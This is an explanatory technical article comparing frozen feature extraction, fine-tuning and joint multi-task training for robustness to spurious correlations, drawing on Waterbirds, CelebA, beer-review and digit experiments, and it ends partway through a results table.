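# Frozen feature extractors, fine-tuning and multi-task learning compared for robustness to spurious features

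## How do frozen transfer, fine-tuning and multi-task training work, and what is a spurious feature?

Transfer learning means training a neural network on one task, the source task, and then using the features it learned for another, the target task. It is most useful when the target task has few labelled examples. In *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, Lippl and Lindsey (2023) give foundation models as a familiar modern example. Developers train these models on a data-rich general task, such as predicting the next word, and then adapt them to a narrower one. Lippl and Lindsey also mention that a model can inherit undesirable biases from the source task.

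Many of these biases come from spurious features, properties of the input that predict the label in the training data but not in general. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) uses a collection of chest X-rays as a test case. Most of the images of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) also show a chest drain, the tube used to treat it. A network can score well by detecting the tube, but it will then miss untreated patients. Whether a network still relies on such a shortcut in a new task depends on how its features are transferred and on whether the shortcut predicts the label in the source data, the target data or both.

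### Three ways to transfer features

A classifier can be written as a composition f = h ∘ φ. The feature extractor φ is every layer except the last, and it turns an input, such as a photograph, into a vector of numbers called features. The head h is the final layer and is usually linear. It computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights of both parts to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. Lₛ and Lₜ denote the average loss on the source and target data. Training on the source data produces an extractor φₛ and a head hₛ. The target task needs a new head because it has its own labels.

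Frozen transfer keeps φₛ as it is and fits only that new head:

minimise Lₜ(h ∘ φₛ) over h.

Lippl and Lindsey call frozen transfer linear probing, while Bao, Chang and Barzilay (2022), in *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features*, call it REUSE. With a linear head and the usual classification loss, it amounts to logistic regression on fixed inputs. The new head can use only the information that φₛ has kept, which it weights according to the target data.

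Full fine-tuning also begins with φₛ and a fresh head, but updates every weight:

minimise Lₜ(h ∘ φ) over h and φ, starting from φ = φₛ.

Without its last clause, this is the objective for training on the target task alone, so the source task affects the result only through the starting point. A large network can fit the same examples in many different ways, and the starting point influences which of them gradient descent finds. Lippl and Lindsey derive this influence exactly for a very simple class of networks. Among all the solutions that fit the target data perfectly, fine-tuning in these networks selects the one that minimises a penalty, which depends partly on the size of the source-task weights.

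Joint multi-task training has no second stage. One extractor serves both tasks from the beginning, with a separate head for each:

minimise Lₛ(hₛ ∘ φ) + λLₜ(hₜ ∘ φ) over φ, hₛ and hₜ.

The number λ sets the weight of the target task. In joint training, the source data influence φ throughout, whereas in fine-tuning their influence can fade. Bao and colleagues expected joint training to be more flexible than a frozen extractor, because φ can adapt to the target data, but more constrained than fine-tuning, because the source task limits how much φ over-uses spurious features. They also changed the source term of the plain formula by splitting the source data into subsets with opposite spurious correlations and minimising the loss on the worst subset. The target term remained an ordinary average. Their multi-task results therefore describe joint training that already includes some protection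 against spurious features in the source term.

### Core features, spurious features and environments

A core feature's relation to the label holds across the conditions of interest, while a spurious feature's correlation with the label weakens, vanishes or reverses when conditions change. Izmailov and colleagues define a spurious feature as one that predicts the label but has no causal relation to it. Bao and colleagues instead define features statistically, as stable or unstable. An unstable feature's correlation with the label differs between environments, which are portions of the data collected or constructed under different conditions.

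One constructed example uses beer reviews, where the task is to judge whether the reviewer liked a particular aspect of the beer, such as its aroma. Each review has an artificial token added to it. The token agreed with the correct label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in another, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. The reviewer's own words kept the same meaning in all three. A classifier that relied only on the token would be right on most of the training reviews but wrong on 90% of the test reviews.

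The causal and statistical definitions do not always identify the same features as spurious. If a feature has no causal connection to the label but correlates with it equally strongly in every available environment, comparing environments will not show that it is spurious.

The same feature can be core for one task and spurious for another. In images of handwritten digits where colour and digit are correlated, colour is spurious if the task is to name the digit but core if the task is to name the colour. Bao and colleagues conclude that inputs and labels alone may not contain enough information to determine which feature a model should avoid. The missing information has to come from another source, such as several environments or a related task.

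### Groups and the worst group

The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land, so the background is a spurious feature.

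A group is the set of all examples with the same label and the same value of the spurious feature. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, and *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) lists their sizes. The last column of the table adds a hypothetical classifier that uses only the background.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images | Accuracy of a background-only classifier |
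|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,225 | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,225 | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 100% |

This classifier uses no information about the birds themselves, yet it is right on 95% of the training images. On the test set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, it is right on half the images. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is zero.

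Real networks fail less completely. The networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy. The average is this high partly because they weighted each group's test accuracy by the group's share of the training set. Under that weighting, a 40% error rate on waterbirds on land lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

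CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, is the second dataset that recurs in this literature. The usual task is to predict whether a person has blond hair, with gender as the spurious feature, since 94% of the people labelled blond are women. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues measured 94.8% average accuracy on CelebA and 41.1% on the worst group. The test set has 180 blond men, so a difference of a few points between two methods may be noise.

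Ordinary training produces these gaps because of what it minimises. Average-loss training, also called empirical risk minimisation or ERM, minimises the mean loss over all examples. On Waterbirds that mean equals

0.730 × loss(landbird, land) + 0.038 × loss(landbird, water) + 0.012 × loss(waterbird, land) + 0.220 × loss(waterbird, water).

The groups that contradict the background shortcut have a combined weight of 0.05. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the weighted sum with the largest of the four losses, so training improves whichever group is currently worst. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for every group and raises the weights of groups with high loss during training. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, which many real datasets lack.

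Group DRO also fails without strong regularisation, meaning measures that stop a network from fitting its training data perfectly. A large network can memorise all four groups, so that even the worst group's training loss is close to zero and group DRO has almost no error left to reduce. With standard settings on CelebA, group DRO and average-loss training both scored 41.1% on the worst group. A much stronger penalty on large weights raised group DRO's score to 86.7%. The same penalty lowered the score for average-loss training to 37.8%, because the network could no longer fit all the data and the rare group was the first to be fitted poorly.

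Worst-group accuracy varies widely with such choices. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues obtained 60.0% when they trained on average loss to convergence and 6.7% when they stopped after one pass through the data. Izmailov and colleagues report 68.8%. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, report 73.8% on a version of the dataset that they generated with a similar recipe. So comparisons between transfer methods are safest within a single study.

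### What the features encode and what the head uses

A network that predicts from the background might have learned nothing about birds, or it might have learned about both birds and backgrounds and given the background too much weight. These failures need different fixes, and telling them apart requires looking at φ and h separately.

An extractor encodes a property if a simple classifier fitted to the features φ(x) can recover it. A head uses the property if changing only that property changes the head's prediction. In a simplified case, φ yields two numbers, b for the bird and a for the background, and the head computes the score w₁b + w₂a. The extractor encodes the background whatever the value of w₂, but the head uses it only if w₂ is not zero. This simplification has some empirical support, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's score for a Waterbirds image is close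 to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

To find out what networks with poor worst-group accuracy had learned, researchers trained them on Waterbirds and then tested them on the same kind of birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% on ordinary test images to 93.7% on grey. In a second test, the training set contained no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water, so the background predicted the label perfectly. Worst-group accuracy was then 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% on grey. A network trained on balanced backgrounds scored only slightly higher on grey, at 94.7%. All of these networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, which might explain why they could recognise birds. But similar results appeared on other datasets without pretraining.

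Izmailov and colleagues discarded the head, kept the extractor frozen and fitted a new head on group-balanced data, in which every group is equally frequent. On Waterbirds, this raised the worst-group accuracy of an average-loss network from 68.8% to 91.1%, while that of a group DRO network went from 90.6% to 90.0%. The new heads nearly eliminated the gap of more than 20 points between the two networks, so most of group DRO's advantage had come from better weighting in the last layer. The same technique can measure how strongly an extractor encodes the spurious feature if the new head is fitted to predict the background instead of the bird.

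However, the network does not always learn the core feature well enough for a new head to use it. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with an easy digit, the spurious feature, above a harder picture, the core feature. When the digit predicted the label perfectly and the harder picture showed a car or a truck, a new head could not recover the core feature well. *Freeze then Train* (2022) shows theoretically that average-loss training learns core features properly only if their relation to the label is much less noisy than that of the spurious features.

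Hill and colleagues varied the group balance of the data used to train the network and the data used to refit its head. Refitting the head brought significant gains only when the head's data were better balanced. Their experiments concern a single task, but frozen transfer is the same operation with new labels, which suggests that the balance of the target data will matter a great deal there too.

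Bao and colleagues observed that a source classifier can make unbiased predictions while its extractor still encodes the spurious feature. The classifier's head had learned to give that feature no weight, but frozen transfer discards that head.

### Where the bias sits

Source-side bias is a spurious correlation in the source training data, and target-side bias is one in the target training data. Three situations need separate treatment. In each, the same feature is spurious for both tasks, and worst-group accuracy on the target task measures success.

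Sometimes only the source data are biased. For example, a network might be trained on Waterbirds and then transferred to a new pair of bird species, each photographed equally often on land and on water. The background no longer predicts the label, so training the head on the target data does not systematically favor using it. Transfer is robust here if the target model does as well on its worst group as it would with an extractor trained on unbiased source data. The model could still fall short if the extractor encodes the core feature poorly, or if there are so few target examples that the background correlates with the labels by chance.

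Bao and colleagues ran experiments in which both the source and target data contained spurious correlations, but source training was designed to make the model ignore the spurious feature. They divided the Waterbirds species into two tasks, seabirds against landbirds and waterfowl against other landbirds. On the source task, the training method could compare two environments in which the background correlated with the label to different degrees. The target task had only one biased environment and no group labels, and even the validation data, used for choices such as when to stop training, had the same bias. A CelebA version used eyeglasses as the source task and blond hair as the target task, with younger and older people as the two environments.

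Transfer is robust in this setting if protection against spurious features carries over to the target task, so the transferred model should beat one trained on the target data alone. Standard transfer often failed to beat that baseline in these experiments. The upper benchmark, which Bao and colleagues call the oracle, is group DRO trained on the target task with the true groups known.

Finally, both datasets may be biased, with no mitigation applied to either. Training on the source task then produces an extractor that encodes the spurious feature, and using that feature lowers the head's loss on the target data. None of the three objectives, when written with average losses, penalizes this. A modest standard for robust transfer is that the source bias should not reduce worst-group accuracy below that of training on the biased target data alone. A stricter standard is that transfer should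 improve on that accuracy.

In an experiment with data of this kind, *BiasFlow* (2026) freezes an extractor trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where gender is spurious, and fits a new head to predict smiling from data in which gender is again a shortcut. Group DRO reached 74.0% worst-group accuracy on smiling, and adding a regulariser that acts on the extractor raised this to 79.6%. However, adding the same regulariser to three other debiasing methods lowered their worst-group accuracy.

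## How do the three methods compare on the same tasks?

Bao and colleagues compared frozen transfer, fine-tuning and joint training on the same twelve pairs of tasks. In each pair, the source and target data are both biased, but only the source data come in two environments that help the training method counter the bias.

Averaged over the twelve pairs, a model trained only on the target data reached 55.2% accuracy, compared with 43.7% for frozen transfer, 55.8% for fine-tuning and 56.4% for joint training. The oracle, which uses the true target groups, reached 79.6%. On average, then, using a robust source model helped little on the target task, and freezing its extractor lowered accuracy. But results varied widely across pairs. Frozen transfer came within five points of the oracle on one pair of bird tasks and fell more than 20 points below target-only training on every pair of beer-review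 tasks.

### The twelve pairs

The pairs come from four datasets. In the digit dataset, one task is to tell the odd digits apart and the other is to do the same for the even digits, so each task has five classes. The spurious feature is the background colour. In the beer reviews, the three tasks are to judge the reviewer's opinion of the beer's look, aroma or palate, which gives six ordered pairs of source and target. The spurious feature is the artificial token described earlier.

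The third dataset, ASK2ME, consists of medical abstracts about genes that raise the risk of cancer. Its two tasks concern incidence and penetrance, which is the chance that a carrier of a mutation develops the disease. The spurious feature is an attribute that marks breast cancer. The bird tasks, seabirds and waterfowl, are the two divisions of Waterbirds from the previous section, with the background as the spurious feature.

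The strength of the spurious correlation varies considerably between the datasets. A correlation of 1 means the feature predicts the label perfectly, 0 means it carries no information about the label, and a negative value means it tends to indicate the wrong label.

| Dataset | Two source environments | Target training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.87 and 0.75 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
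| Beer reviews | 0.60 and 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.80 |
| Abstracts, penetrance | 0.31 and 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Abstracts, incidence | 0.44 and 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Birds, waterfowl | 0.36 and 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Birds, seabirds | 0.39 and 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.00 |

The scores for these pairs are accuracies over the whole test set, not worst-group accuracies. The abstract and bird test sets are balanced, so the spurious feature is useless, but the digit and beer-review test sets are shifted so that it is misleading. The same reliance on a shortcut therefore lowers accuracy more in some datasets than in others. A beer-review classifier that used only the token would score 10%, while a bird classifier that used only the background would score about 50%. An average over all twelve pairs mixes scores that are not on the same scale.

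### Protecting the source model

The source training uses PI, an algorithm that Bao, Chang and Barzilay introduced in *Predict then Interpolate* (2021). The more obvious approach, applying group DRO with the two environments as groups, fails when the spurious feature correlates positively with the label in both. Any mixture of the two environments then has a positive correlation as well, so using the feature still helps the model predict the label.

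PI instead trains a classifier on one environment, runs it on the other, and separates the examples it gets right from those it gets wrong. To see why this helps, suppose a core feature agrees with the label 80% of the time in both environments, while a spurious feature agrees 100% of the time in the first and 90% in the second. A classifier trained on the first environment will copy the spurious feature. In the second environment, it will be right on the 90% of examples where the spurious feature agrees with the label and wrong on the other 10%. The correlation between the spurious feature and the label is therefore 1 among its correct predictions and −1 among its mistakes.

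PI repeats the procedure with the environments swapped, then trains the final model with group DRO over all the resulting subsets. A model that predicted from the spurious feature alone would fail completely on the mistakes, so the final model does best by using the core feature. Frozen transfer and fine-tuning start from this model's extractor. Joint training uses the same subsets in its source term.

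### Results for each pair

All the methods used the same kind of network and the same range of hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training. Each score is a mean over five runs.

| Source → target | Target-only | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Joint | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd → even digits | 12.3 | 14.4 | 11.2 | 11.6 | 68.7 |
| Even → odd digits | 9.7 | 19.2 | 11.5 | 10.1 | 67.8 |
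| Look → aroma | 55.5 | 31.9 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 77.3 |
| Look → palate | 46.9 | 22.8 | 49.3 | 52.8 | 74.0 |
| Aroma → look | 63.9 | 40.1 | 65.2 | 64.0 | 80.1 |
| Aroma → palate | 46.9 | 14.0 | 47.9 | 50.0 | 74.0 |
| Palate → look | 63.9 | 40.4 | 64.3 | 63.1 | 80.1 |
| Palate → aroma | 55.5 | 23.1 | 54.5 | 56.5 | 77.3 |
| Penetrance → incidence | 79.3 | 71.7 | 79.3 | 71.1 | 84.8 |
| Incidence → penetrance | 71.6 | 64.1 | 72.0 | 61.9 | 78.3 |
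| Waterfowl → seabirds | 81.8 | 87.8 | 82.0 | 88.0 | 93.7 |
| Seabirds → waterfowl | 75.1 | 94.6 | 78.2 | 93.5 | 98.9 |
| Average | 55.2 | 43.7 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 79.6 |

Half of the pairs are beer reviews, which lower the average for frozen transfer. If each of the four datasets counts equally, frozen transfer averages about 51% and target-only training about 55%, a gap of 4 points instead of 11.5. The averages for fine-tuning and joint training hardly change. But the oracle scores higher than every transfer method on every pair. Bao and colleagues' own method, which transfers information about the spurious feature instead of the extractor, averaged 79.3%.

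### Digits

Target scores on the digit task are between 10% and 19%, below the roughly 20% expected from random guessing among five classes. The models scored this low because they relied heavily on colour, whichever method supplied their features. Colour matches the label about 90% of the time in the target training data but only 10% of the time in the test data, so a classifier that follows colour alone scores 10%. Deliberate noise in the labels limits a classifier that ignores colour to about 75%.

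This noise also makes colour the better predictor during training, because colour is right about 90% of the time and the digit's shape only about 75%. Minimising the average target loss therefore strongly favours using colour.

The source models had learned to classify by shape, so poor source training cannot explain the failure. On their own source tasks, where the test colours were just as misleading, they scored 70% to 71%, slightly above the oracle's score on the same digits. Frozen transfer kept every weight of the extractor, yet the target classifiers scored 14.4% and 19.2%, which is a little higher than target-only training but no better than guessing.

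The contrast was even sharper with joint training, where the source heads scored about 70% and the target heads, using the same features, scored 11.6% and 10.1%. The shared extractor thus encoded colour, which the target heads relied on and the source heads made little use of.

### Birds

On the bird tasks, target-only training reached 81.8% accuracy for seabirds and 75.1% for waterfowl. Frozen transfer raised these scores to 87.8% and 94.6%, closing about half of the gap to the oracle for seabirds and about four fifths for waterfowl. Joint training did about as well, at 88.0% and 93.5%. Fine-tuning started from the same robust extractor as frozen transfer but reached only 82.0% and 78.2%, close to the target-only scores.

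Frozen transfer's accuracy also varied less between runs. For waterfowl, its standard deviation across the five runs was 1.6 points, compared with 6.3 for target-only training and 8.1 for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning's 3-point advantage over target-only training on that task is well within this variation, but frozen transfer's 19.5-point advantage is not.

In the bird experiments, both the source and target data were biased, and protection was applied only to the source. The results are therefore an exception to the claim that robustness does not carry over to a biased target task.

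### Text

Frozen transfer performed worst overall on text. It averaged 28.7% over the six beer-review pairs, compared with 55.4% for target-only training, and lost between 7 and 8 points on the two pairs of medical abstracts. Fine-tuning stayed within 2.4 points of target-only training on all eight text pairs. Joint training's results varied by dataset, with a gain of 5.9 points on one beer-review pair but losses of 8.2 and 9.7 points on the abstracts.

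Bao and colleagues attribute the difference between the bird and text results to low-level features. Image tasks can share many of these, such as edges, so an extractor trained on one task remains useful for another. But the words that reveal an opinion about a beer's look are quite different from those about its palate. An extractor trained on one aspect may discard words needed to predict the other, and a frozen extractor cannot relearn them.

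This explains why frozen text features would be weak, but weak features alone should give accuracy near 50%. The frozen beer-review classifiers scored only 14.0% to 40.4%. Since the token points to the wrong label in 90% of the test reviews, the new heads must have relied on it. The extractors evidently preserved the token better than they preserved the relevant words.

The beer-review source models were also less robust than the digit ones. The palate model used for the frozen transfers scored 57.2% and 59.2% on its own test reviews, depending on the pair, while the oracle for palate scored 74.0%. The look and aroma models fell about 10 and 9 points short of their oracles. Some of the reliance on the token may therefore have come directly from source models that were not fully protected against it. Joint training protected the source head better, with source scores between 71.2% and 76.0%,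 but its target scores remained near those of target-only training.

The digit results also show that dividing the tasks into images and text is too simple. The digits are images with many edges in common, but frozen transfer left target accuracy on them below 20%.

### Portraits

The CelebA experiment, which transfers from predicting eyeglasses to predicting blond hair, used correlations that occur naturally in the data. Training and validation for the target task used only images of older people. For each of CelebA's 40 attributes except blond hair and age, Bao and colleagues divided the test images into four groups by that attribute and hair colour, and recorded the accuracy of the worst group. They then averaged these worst-group accuracies over the 38 attributes.

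They also trained the source model with three methods other than PI, all of which make the features of the two environments more similar. DANN trains the extractor against a second network that predicts which environment an example comes from. C-DANN does the same within each class, and MMD penalises a statistical distance between the two sets of features.

The mean worst-group score was 61.0% for target-only training, 47.6% to 55.3% for frozen transfer, 50.6% to 66.8% for fine-tuning and 64.4% for joint training. The table also gives the accuracy averaged over the four groups, which measures how well a model recognises blond hair overall, and the median worst-group score over the 38 attributes, which is less affected by a few extreme scores than the mean.

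| Method and source training | Accuracy averaged over groups | Worst group, mean | Worst group, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target-only | 85.1 | 61.0 | 72.0 |
| Frozen, PI | 64.1 | 47.6 | 52.6 |
| Frozen, DANN | 72.3 | 55.3 | 64.6 |
| Frozen, C-DANN | 68.6 | 53.2 | 57.3 |
| Frozen, MMD | 61.3 | 50.6 | 55.3 |
| Fine-tuned, PI | 85.3 | 63.1 | 71.0 |
| Fine-tuned, DANN | 80.5 | 50.6 | 61.4 |
| Fine-tuned, C-DANN | 85.6 | 62.0 | 73.5 |
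| Fine-tuned, MMD | 86.8 | 66.8 | 74.5 |
| Joint | 85.2 | 64.4 | 71.6 |

Frozen transfer performed poorly here mainly because features for detecting eyeglasses contain little information about hair colour. Its accuracy was lower than that of target-only training in every group, and much lower overall, but the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was smaller, at 11 to 17 points compared with 24.

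The one large exception to that evenness came when eyeglasses defined the groups. Frozen transfer then had a worst-group accuracy of 0% to 15.4%, compared with 60.0% for target-only training. The core feature of the source task had apparently become a shortcut for the target task. On the usual CelebA test, where gender defines the groups, frozen transfer did better than target-only training, scoring 26.5% to 43.3% against 22.9%.

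Joint training's small lead over target-only training in the means is fragile. Target-only training scored zero on goatee, no beard, sideburns, necktie and five o'clock shadow. Joint training scored 77.1% on the first three, and without those three it would have the lower mean. Such scores probably come from tiny groups. The various methods' scores for neckties include 0%, 16.7%, 20% and 50%, as would be expected if the group contained only a handful of portraits.

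Without these five attributes, target-only training averages 70.3%, joint training 67.1% and the best fine-tuned model 69.9%. This comparison favors the baseline because it excludes the attributes on which the baseline fails completely, so the medians are a fairer check. By median, joint training is level with target-only training, and the best fine-tuned model is 2.5 points ahead. Frozen transfer is behind on every measure.

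### How fair is the comparison?

The oracle had another advantage besides knowing the groups during training. Bao and colleagues chose hyperparameters for the oracle and their own method by worst-group accuracy on the validation data, but they used average accuracy for target-only training and the three transfer methods. Because the validation data had the same bias as the training data, selecting by average accuracy favors models that rely on the shortcut.

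In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms and, on six representative datasets, compared rules for deciding when to stop training. Stopping at the highest overall validation accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points lower, on average, than stopping at the best possible point. The gap was 18.6 points on CelebA, 30.9 on a collection of chest X-rays and only 1.9 on photographs of cats and dogs. A rule based on the accuracy of the worst class, which requires no group labels, reduced the average gap to 1.8 points.

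Selection could therefore explain a good part of the oracle's lead on text and birds, although it should affect accuracy on a whole test set less than worst-group accuracy. It is very unlikely to explain the lead of around 50 points on digits. The ranking of the three transfer methods is more reliable because all three used the same selection rule, but the rule may not have affected them equally. Fine-tuning can change the whole extractor to exploit a shortcut, so a bad stopping point could hurt it more than it hurts a frozen extractor with a new head.

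The contrast between birds and digits is harder to interpret because the two experiments differed in several ways. Background had a correlation below 0.4 with the label in the bird target data, while colour had a correlation of 0.87 with the digit labels. The standard Waterbirds training set also has a correlation of about 0.87, judging by its group sizes, so frozen transfer succeeded on birds when the target data was much less biased than the usual benchmark. But weak bias was not enough for success, since frozen transfer still lowered accuracy on the medical abstracts, where the correlations were 0.31 and 0.44.

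The bird data are also scarce. Waterbirds contains 11,788 images, and the experiment needed four environments for each of two tasks, so an environment would average fewer than 1,500 images even if the experiment used them all. Retraining a whole network on so few examples is risky, which favours a frozen extractor. That risk may also explain why the scores for target-only training and fine-tuning varied so much between runs.

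Pretraining is probably the most important difference. The digit network started from random weights, while the bird and portrait networks started from weights pretrained on a large collection of photographs. Target-only training on birds, as Bao and colleagues call it, is therefore already a form of fine-tuning, with the pretraining data as an earlier source task.

Pretrained features can be enough for Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues took pretrained networks that had not been trained on Waterbirds and fitted only new heads, using group-balanced data. Training the extractors on Waterbirds as well did not significantly improve the results. Kirichenko and colleagues, however, found that ImageNet features performed far worse on the spurious-correlation benchmarks than features from networks trained on the benchmark data, when both received new heads. Yang and colleagues found consistent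 gains in worst-group accuracy with larger and more varied pretraining datasets.

The success of joint training can also depend on pretraining. *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (2023) combines a classification task with an auxiliary task of filling in hidden parts of the input. On Waterbirds and a set of online comments, this combination was a viable remedy for poor worst-group accuracy only when the network was already pretrained. The proposed reason is that a network starting from random weights cannot learn the auxiliary task well from so little data, so the auxiliary task does not limit its use of spurious features. Bao and colleagues used a different kind of source task, but this result suggests that the difference between joint training on birds and on digits may not be due to the images alone.

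However, pretraining can reduce one bias while introducing another. *ModelDiff* (2022) compares Waterbirds classifiers that started from ImageNet weights with others that started from random weights. The classifiers that started from random weights treated yellow as a sign of a landbird, and pretraining reduced this dependence. But pretraining also introduced a dependence on human faces, so inserting patches of faces into the background made the pretrained classifiers more likely to predict a landbird.

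Two extra runs would help distinguish these explanations. One would fit a head on the biased bird data using the original ImageNet extractor, with no source training. The other would use an extractor trained on the source birds with ordinary average-loss training. If either matched the 87.8% and 94.6% of frozen transfer, the robust source training would have contributed little to those results. Bao and colleagues' comparison includes neither run, so the bird results show that freezing the extractor helped, but not that it helped by preserving the robustness to backgrounds learned on the source task.

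## Why can frozen features carry a spurious feature that the source classifier ignored?

A source classifier can ignore a feature by giving it zero weight in the head, but frozen transfer discards that head and keeps the feature extractor. New heads could therefore classify by colour on the digit tasks even though the source heads had classified by shape.

Source training also does little to remove an ignored feature from the extractor, because the loss depends on the extractor's features only through the head. If the head gives a feature s, such as the background, the weight wₛ, then the gradient of the loss with respect to s is wₛ times its gradient with respect to the score. When wₛ is zero, this gradient is zero too, and the source loss is the same however clearly the extractor encodes s. A penalty on large weights might still shrink an unused feature over time.

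### A worked example

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a frozen extractor outputs two features, c and s, each also +1 or −1. The core feature c agrees with the label 75% of the time in every dataset. The spurious feature s agrees with it 80% of the time in the target training data but only 10% of the time at test. Given the label, c and s are independent. The source head gave s a weight of zero, so the source classifier is robust and the bias that matters is in the target training data.

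The new head computes a score, w_c·c + wₛ·s, and predicts +1 if the score is positive. With enough data, logistic regression makes this score equal the log odds of the label. Because the two features are independent given the label, Bayes' rule lets their log odds simply add up:

ln [P(y = +1 | c, s) / P(y = −1 | c, s)] = c · ln(0.75/0.25) + s · ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.10c + 1.39s.

The weights are ln 3 and ln 4. Since 1.39 is larger than 1.10, the head follows the spurious feature whenever the two conflict.

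| Core feature | Spurious feature | Share of target training data | Share of test data | Score in favour of the correct label | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60% | 7.5% | 2.48 | Right |
| Wrong | Right | 20% | 2.5% | 0.29 | Right |
| Right | Wrong | 15% | 67.5% | −0.29 | Wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5% | 22.5% | −2.48 | Wrong |

The new classifier is right on 80% of the training data and 10% of the test data. In the groups where the spurious feature contradicts the label, its accuracy is 0%. A classifier with the source weights would have scored 75% in every group, but its average training loss would have been 0.56 instead of 0.42. Minimizing average loss therefore moves the classifier away from the more robust source weights, even if training starts from them.

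With group-balanced target data, the spurious feature agrees with the label half the time, so its weight is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The head then predicts from c alone and scores 75% in every group. The extractor is unchanged, and s is still one of its two outputs.

The target data need not be perfectly balanced for this to work. If s agreed with the label 70% of the time, its weight would be 0.85, and the head would still follow c whenever the two features conflicted. The head would switch to following s at 75%, where the two features predict equally well. Real extractors output hundreds of graded features, so accuracy should change more gradually than in this example.

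### The scale of the features

A head can also rely more on the spurious feature than on a more predictive core feature if the extractor outputs the core feature on a small scale. In the version where s agrees with the label 70% of the time, suppose the extractor outputs 0.1c instead of c. An unregularised head can keep the same predictions by making the weight on c ten times larger. But most heads are trained with a penalty on squared weights, and a weight ten times larger adds a hundred times as much to that penalty.

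If the penalty is 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights, c and s contribute 0.97 and 0.74 to the score at the original scale, so the head's prediction matches c. After the shrinking, they contribute 0.10 and 0.76, so the prediction matches s instead. Test accuracy falls from 75% to 10%, even though the extractor's output still determines c exactly. A source task that makes little use of the target's core feature might produce such an extractor.

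Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, derive this effect for any number of features. They rotate the features into uncorrelated directions, where direction j has variance λⱼ and contributes vⱼ to the score per standard deviation. The penalty on the head then becomes

τ · Σⱼ vⱼ² / λⱼ,

where τ sets its strength. Low-variance directions are expensive to use. A similar preference appears without any penalty when a linear head can separate the training data perfectly, because gradient descent then approaches the classifier with the widest margin between the classes, which also favours high-variance directions.

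Whitening removes this preference by rescaling every direction to the same variance before fitting the head. Standardisation, the more common procedure, rescales each feature separately and leaves the correlations between them unchanged.

Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on features from networks fine-tuned on biased data. They fitted the heads to data balanced by class but not by group, so the heads learned from biased data too. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over unprocessed features and by 23.6 points over standardised ones. It also brought a significant gain on CelebA, but no significant change on MultiNLI. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and negation words are a spurious sign of contradiction.

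Whitening helps when a spurious feature is influential because of its scale. Holstege and colleagues simulated a core feature that was almost noiseless and a spurious feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time but was five times larger. Without whitening, the head used the spurious feature for most examples and fitted the exceptions with random noise features. Holstege and colleagues also prove a formula for the head's weights on whitened data, which holds in the limit of many examples and even more noise features. With the simulation's settings, the formula gives contributions of about 0.97 for the core feature and 0.02 for the spurious one.

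In the original worked example, whitening would not help, because s predicts the training labels better than c does at any scale. On MultiNLI, whitening did move the classifier towards lower-variance directions, but these were no more robust. Negation words may not correspond to high-variance features, and the classifier may need those words to label some of the sentence pairs correctly.

### Evidence that networks keep both features

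The worked example assumes that the extractor outputs both features intact. Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether real networks do this by fitting new heads to group-balanced data, as in the Waterbirds experiment described earlier. This procedure is called deep feature reweighting or last-layer retraining. In transfer learning terms, the source and target tasks are the same, but only the source data are biased.

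The most controlled test used the two-part images described earlier. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed one of a harder pair (7 or 9, coat or dress, car or truck). In training, the bottom half always matched the label, while the top half matched it in 95%, 99% or 100% of the images. At 100%, the networks scored 0% on the worst group in all three versions. New heads still classified the harder digits and the clothes with high accuracy, but not the vehicles. At 95% and 99%, the new heads nearly matched, on all three pairs, networks trained without the top digit.

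Fitting a new head is a better test here than blanking out the top digit. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network might treat the blank half as a 1 and still use it to predict.

Kirichenko and colleagues then applied the method to four standard datasets. In the fourth, CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims.

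| Dataset | Worst group, original head | Worst group, new head | Worst group, group DRO | Average, original head | Average, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
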